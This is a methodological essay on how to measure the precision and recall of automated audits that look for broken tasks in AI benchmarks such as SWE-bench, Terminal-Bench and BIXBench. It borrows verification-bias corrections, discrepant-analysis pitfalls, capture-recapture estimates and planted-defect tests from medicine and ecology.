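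In February, OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It retracted that advice in July, according to *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026). OpenAI noted in the retraction that the best models' score on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Its engineers found 249 of the flagged tasks broken, while its model-assisted review found 200. "Not broken" was never the most common human label for a flagged task.

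### What maintainers' records leave out

Maintainers mostly fix what users report, and users report unfair failures more readily than undeserved passes. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, repairs centered on the tests raised the pass rates of five tasks from at most 15% to above 50%, and these five accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Some repairs made tasks stricter, but finding a lenient test usually requires someone to try wrong answers on purpose, as *Veritas* did with the later Terminal-Bench 4.0, where six of 66 tasks accepted a corrupted output. An audit that is good at finding lenient tests will get little credit for it when scored against a list based on users' complaints.

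A task that the maintainers left alone may still be flawed. They may have rejected a report about it or not yet read one, a delay that also affected the ProgramBench findings. Wang and colleagues judged eight ABA findings on other Terminal-Bench tasks fully correct, but all eight would count as false alarms if pull request 53 were the only standard.

The changes can be hard to interpret. Maintainers often repair a real fault and add precautions in the same change, such as raising a memory limit that had nearly caused failures. Buchanan and colleagues also found that some proposed fixes treated only the symptom, for example by relaxing a text pattern in a test when the problem was elsewhere. If the maintainers accept such a fix, the answer key records the wrong cause, and an auditor that names the right one gets no credit.

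Removing a task in an update is weaker evidence that the task was defective than repairing it. OpenAI says its 2024 filter was probably overzealous, since one severe rating out of three was enough to discard a problem. An answer key that counts every discarded SWE-bench problem as defective would therefore penalize an auditor for correctly passing sound ones. OpenAI published the individual annotations, so researchers could restrict the key to problems that all three reviewers rated as severely flawed.

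Public corrections can also end up in the training data of the models that auditors use. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, and discussions of a benchmark's defects are just as public. Turning off web search, as Buchanan and colleagues did, stops a model from looking up a correction, but the model could still reproduce one from its training data. The safest test uses corrections published after the model's training data ends, so each new generation of models needs a newer set.

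Buchanan and colleagues avoided several of these problems in a smaller test on Harbor-Index, a still-unfinished collection of tasks from 29 benchmarks. They ran their audit on 34 randomly selected tasks, and the Harbor-Index team manually reviewed all 34, including those the audit had not flagged. The team confirmed defects in 12 of the 14 flagged tasks. It also found defects that the audit had missed, including a wrong reference answer in a biology question, grading that varied from run to run, and a question from Humanity's Last Exam with two plausible answers.

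## Estimating the defects that neither authors nor experts have found

The Harbor-Index team reviewed tasks that an audit had passed, but few benchmark teams do this, so for most benchmarks nobody knows how many defects remain. Medical researchers have a similar problem with screening tests, because doctors seldom follow up negative results, and so do software inspectors, who don't know how many bugs they have missed. Both fields have ways to judge a detector without a complete list of what it should have found, but some depend on assumptions that can easily be false for benchmark audits.

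### Sampling the tasks that an audit passed

A study of a medical test will overstate the test's recall if doctors mostly check the positive results, an error called verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a scan that screens 500 people for cancer. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the people with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

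That figure ignores any cancers among the 360 people with normal scans and no biopsy. The standard correction, from Begg and Greenes (1983), applies the cancer rate among the biopsied people in each scan group to the whole group. Two-thirds of the 100 abnormal scans gives about 67 cancers, and one-eighth of the 400 normal scans gives 50. The scan's recall is therefore 67/117, or 57%. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this problem, called verification bias, in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

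Benchmark audits often review no unflagged tasks, so they lack even the equivalent of the 40 extra biopsies. In SWE-Bench Pro, the filter flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI's engineers found 249 of them broken but reviewed none of the 445 unflagged tasks. The filter's recall among the reviewed tasks is 100% by construction, because every reviewed task had been flagged. Reviewing a random sample of the 445 would allow an estimate of recall across the whole benchmark. If the engineers reviewed 100 of them and found 10 broken, they could estimate that about 45 of the 445 are broken and that recall is about 249/(249 + 45), or 85%.

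The table shows how the uncertainty shrinks with larger samples, assuming that 10% of the sampled tasks turn out to be broken:

| Unflagged tasks reviewed | Broken tasks found | 95% interval for the share broken | Resulting interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 3% to 22% | 72% to 94% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% to 18% | 76% to 92% |
| 200 | 20 | 6% to 15% | 79% to 90% |

(The true intervals are somewhat narrower, because each sample is a sizable part of the 445.)

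The width of the 95% interval for recall depends mostly on how many missed defects the sample contains. If *R* is the recall and *k* is the number of missed defects in the sample, the interval is roughly *R* ± 2*R*(1 − *R*)/√*k*. It is widest when recall is 50%, where 25 missed defects give ±10 percentage points. Finding 25 requires sampling about 250 unflagged tasks if 10% of them are defective, or about 1,250 if 2% are, which is more tasks than many benchmarks have.

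The estimate is very unstable when the sample contains few missed defects. In the cancer example, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 normal scans would raise the corrected recall from 57% to 77%, and finding one would raise it to 87%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%, because none of the people with negative tests who were examined further had the disease. One case among them would have lowered the figure to 70%. Similarly, finding no defects in 100 unflagged SWE-Bench Pro tasks would not rule out missed defects. About 3% of all unflagged tasks, or 13, could still be broken, which would put recall at 95%.

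Checking only flagged items does less harm to estimates of precision. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the estimate stays unbiased if the test's result alone determines which cases get checked, but not if other information also affects the choice. Benchmark auditors often use other information, as Tu and colleagues did when they chose which ProgramBench findings to send to the maintainers. Choosing the findings at random would have avoided this problem.

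When several models audit a benchmark, researchers can sample separately from the tasks that no model flagged, the tasks that one model flagged, and so on. Reviewers can then spend more time on the suspicious groups, as long as the final estimate weights each group by its share of the benchmark's tasks. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction of Begg and Greenes to three screening tests in much the same way.

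### Rechecking only the disagreements

If experts have already reviewed a benchmark, it seems efficient to recheck only the tasks on which they and the audit disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US regulator of medical devices, shows what goes wrong in an example with 220 patients. The same numbers work for a hypothetical benchmark of 220 tasks:

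| | Experts found a defect | Experts found no defect |
|---|---|---|
| Audit flagged the task | 40 | 5 |
| Audit passed the task | 4 | 171 |

The audit and the experts agree on 211 tasks, or 95.9%. A panel that is always right then rechecks the other nine. It finds that all five tasks flagged only by the audit are defective and that three of the four flagged only by the experts are sound, so it agrees with the audit on eight of the nine. If the researchers update the table with these verdicts, agreement rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5%.

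In the FDA's example, the true status of every case is known. In benchmark terms, 51 tasks are defective and the audit flagged 44 of them:

| Measure | Before the recheck | After the recheck | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 40/44 = 91% | 45/46 = 98% | 44/51 = 86% |
| Precision | 40/45 = 89% | 45/45 = 100% | 44/45 = 98% |

The recheck made the precision estimate more accurate and the recall estimate less accurate. Six of the 171 tasks that both the audit and the experts passed are defective, and the panel never looked at them. Precision depends only on the 45 flagged tasks, where the panel missed one error, a sound task that both the audit and the experts had flagged.

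A recheck like this can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so it cannot lower apparent agreement. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise it. Here, coin flips would settle about half of the nine disputed tasks in the audit's favor, bringing agreement to about 98%.

Further review of the disputed MMLU questions raised the audit's apparent precision from 49% to at least 91%. This review, too, could not have lowered the figure. The higher figure may still be close to the truth, because the reviewers covered every flagged question that the earlier experts had not marked wrong. If three of the 34 reference answers that both the audit and the earlier experts judged wrong turned out to be right, precision would fall only to 87%. But the review provides no evidence about wrong answers that both the models and the experts accepted.

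The remedy is to recheck some of the agreements too. The FDA says unbiased estimates require this and a reliable standard for the recheck. Reviewers should receive the agreements and disagreements mixed together and unlabeled, or they may look harder for errors in the disputed tasks. The sample of agreements may have to be large. In the example, a random sample of 50 of the 171 tasks that both had passed would contain fewer than two of the six defects on average.

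Statisticians have warned about discrepant analysis for decades. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, called it "a biased and an unscientific method", and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says it is typically not recommended. Researchers still use it. For example, *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive results "improved to 95.3%" after the disagreements were retested.

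*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* is a better model for benchmark auditors. The researchers retested 86 disagreements with a third test, which agreed with the new system in 55. They reported this but left the original results unchanged because the third test could also be wrong.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture-recapture is a method that ecologists use to count animals. A biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of 80 fish includes 20 marked ones. A quarter of the second catch is marked, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake, which makes 400. Software engineers use the same calculation when two people separately inspect a program for bugs:

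total ≈ first list × second list ÷ overlap

The experts listed 24 issues in BIXBench. The audit's list could have 25 defects, counting its 20 exact matches and the five strong possible defects that the experts had not listed. The two lists share 20 defects, so the estimated total is 24 × 25 ÷ 20 = 30. Together they contain 29 different defects, which would leave one undiscovered.

The estimate is still 30 or 31 with either the 19 exact matches that GPT-5.4 accepted or the 17 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted, so the choice of alignment judge hardly matters. The definition of a defect matters much more. Nobody has confirmed the five additions, and if none of them is real, the estimate drops to 24. Tu and colleagues also counted these five by task, after grouping similar findings, but split the experts' revisions into separately fixable issues. One of the five could contain two defects if counted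 the way the revisions were.

The two lists also have different standards for inclusion. The experts' list includes at least one clarification, the request for a decimal proportion, that probably never affected a score, but the audit's additions exclude 44 findings that Tu and colleagues considered valid clarifications with no effect on scoring. If those 44 findings represented 15 separate issues, the audit's list would have 40 items and the estimate would be 48.

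Even with perfect lists, the formula works only if appearing on one list makes a defect no more likely to appear on the other. This is doubtful, because some defects are easier for everyone to see. Suppose that the 50 questions really contain 60 defects. The experts and the audit each have a 90% chance of finding any of the 25 obvious ones and a 5% chance of finding any of the 35 subtle ones:

| | Obvious defects | Subtle defects | All defects |
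|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Expected on each list | 22.5 | 1.75 | 24.25 |
| Expected on both lists | 20.25 | 0.09 | 20.34 |

The formula gives 24.25 × 24.25 ÷ 20.34, or about 29. These lists look almost exactly like the ones for BIXBench, but the benchmark has twice the estimated number of defects. The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap will be small if experts mainly find scientific mistakes and models mainly find mismatches between files.

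The formula fails for a more basic reason on ScienceAgentBench. The authors' list of twelve defects came from the audit, so all twelve are on both lists and the formula gives 12 × 12 ÷ 12 = 12, however many other defects the benchmark contains.

The method suits the wrong answers in MMLU better, provided that the earlier experts had read all 5,406 questions. Both lists consist of questions with a wrong reference answer. The experts listed 85 and the models' unanimous objections led to 63, with 34 on both lists. The estimated total is therefore 85 × 63 ÷ 34, or about 158, which is 44 more than the 114 already known. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 130 to 185. The true number is probably toward the top of that range or above it, since experts and models both catch conspicuous mistakes more easily.

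With three or more lists, statisticians can try to model how the lists depend on one another, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. The FDA warns that several models in a similar family can fit the same data equally well yet give very different estimates, and it recommends reporting the whole range of estimates.

### Planting defects

Researchers can also create a complete list of defects by planting them themselves. They might delete a significance threshold from an instruction, change one number in a reference answer, or loosen a test until it accepts a wrong program. They then run the audit and count how many of the planted defects it finds.

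*Verifying the Verifiers*, by the economists Olaf Willner and David Yanagizawa-Drott, applies this idea to automated checkers of policy research. (A different paper, on coding agents, has the same title.) Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott wrote a catalog of research errors called CRED and tested how many errors of these kinds a checker finds. The first reasoning models found about 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

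The 99% recall is for papers with one error each. Recall falls when a paper has several, perhaps because a checker searches less thoroughly after finding one serious problem. Benchmark tasks often have several defects, as five of the 17 revised BIXBench questions did. An audit may therefore find a smaller share of the defects in real tasks than in test tasks with one planted defect each.

Planted errors also don't show whether a checker's other findings are true, since the original papers may contain errors of their own. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott evaluated precision separately, with an expert, Bente Presse, adjudicating. They used Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it, so their precision result and the 99% recall come from different models.

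*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) handles unplanted findings by giving each system clean copies of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. A panel judged the systems' flags on these copies, counting only clearly false ones as false positives and putting ambiguous ones in a separate category. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of flags were false positives for every system except two open-weight ones.

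That average is low, but the share of false flags varies widely by kind of finding. For the leading systems, 30% of the mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67% of those in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of the flags about general issues. The share of false flags can also rise when their number falls. A more structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false flags on the machine learning papers from 12 to 9, but it also cut the total number of flags from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%. Benchmark auditors should therefore report precision by category and include the counts.

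The main weakness of planted defects is that they may not resemble natural ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten papers, calls this its most important limitation. It suggests weighting the results by how often each kind of error occurs in a random sample of real papers.

Such weights can change the estimated recall substantially. For example, suppose an audit finds 95% of wrong file names and 40% of unstated method choices. If 80% of the planted defects are wrong file names and the rest are unstated choices, its recall is 84%. If those proportions are reversed among real defects, its recall on them is only 51%.

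Mismatches are the easiest benchmark defects to plant, because changing one file without the others creates one. An ambiguous term like BIXBench's "frequency ratio" is harder to imitate, because it has to look natural to whoever wrote it. A test that uses planted defects would therefore probably overstate how well BenchGuard finds real ones.

Using real errors avoids this problem. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 91 errors in published papers, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1%. That result is too old to describe current models, but benchmark researchers can use the same method with published corrections, as they did for Terminal-Bench. However, such tests include only errors that somebody has already noticed.

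### A review design that uses all four

Planting defects is also a way to measure how much human reviewers miss. This matters because reviewers who check a random sample of unflagged tasks find only the defects they recognize, and careful reviewers can miss many, as they did in SWE-bench Verified.

Suppose an audit flags 80 of a benchmark's 400 tasks. The organizers shuffle together all 80, a random 120 of the other 320, and 20 extra tasks with one planted defect each, and give them to reviewers. At least two reviewers with the right expertise examine each task independently. They first try to solve it from the instruction alone, then inspect the reference answer and the scoring, and write down any defects before they see anyone else's findings.

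In a second round, the reviewers judge specific findings from the audit, the other reviewers and any earlier expert revision, including those on which the audit and the experts agreed. Because a language model's style is easy to recognize, the organizers rewrite all the findings in the same short format to hide whether each came from a model or a colleague.

The benchmark's authors then answer questions about what they intended. For the BIXBench question with the missing samples, the organizers would ask why the program drops KL3 and WL3 and whether solvers were supposed to know. The answer may establish that the removal was deliberate, but the reviewers still decide whether a competent analyst could have worked this out from the task. The organizers should set a deadline for replies and report unanswered questions separately.

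If the authors and reviewers still disagree, a specialist with no connection to the benchmark or the audit decides, after running the disputed code where possible. Some findings will remain unresolved. When a medical test gives unclear results, the FDA suggests calculating the overall results twice, once counting the unclear ones as positive and once as negative. Unresolved findings can be handled the same way, counted once as defects and once as non-defects.

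Suppose that the review confirms defects in 60 of the 80 flagged tasks and 9 of the 120 sampled ones. The audit's precision, counted by task, is 75%. At the sample's rate, about 24 of the 320 tasks that the audit passed are defective, so recall is 60/84, or 71%. But if the reviewers noticed only 16 of the 20 planted defects, they probably also missed some natural ones in the sample. Dividing 24 by 0.8 gives 30 defective tasks and lowers recall to 67%. This correction assumes that natural defects are as easy to notice as planted ones and that reviewers missed none in the flagged tasks, where the audit's findings told them where to look. Because the reviewers found only nine defective tasks in the sample, the uncertainty in recall is still about ±14 percentage points.

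Researchers can also make a capture-recapture estimate from the experts' and the audit's separate lists of defects. If this estimate is far below the one from the random sample, both lists probably overrepresent obvious defects.

This much review is expensive, especially for problems as hard as FrontierMath's. If reviewers can check only 30 unflagged problems and find no errors, as many as 10% of the unflagged problems could still be faulty. This limit is weak but better than assuming that all of them are sound.

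Finally, the organizers should publish every finding, including the rejected ones, with its verdict and the reasons. Outsiders could then recalculate precision and challenge rejections that look wrong, and later auditors could avoid repeating false alarms. For a private benchmark, they could publish the counts and reasons without the questions. The ScienceAgentBench and BenchGuard teams could still do this for the findings they discussed, which would show how many findings they considered to arrive at the twelve confirmed defects.
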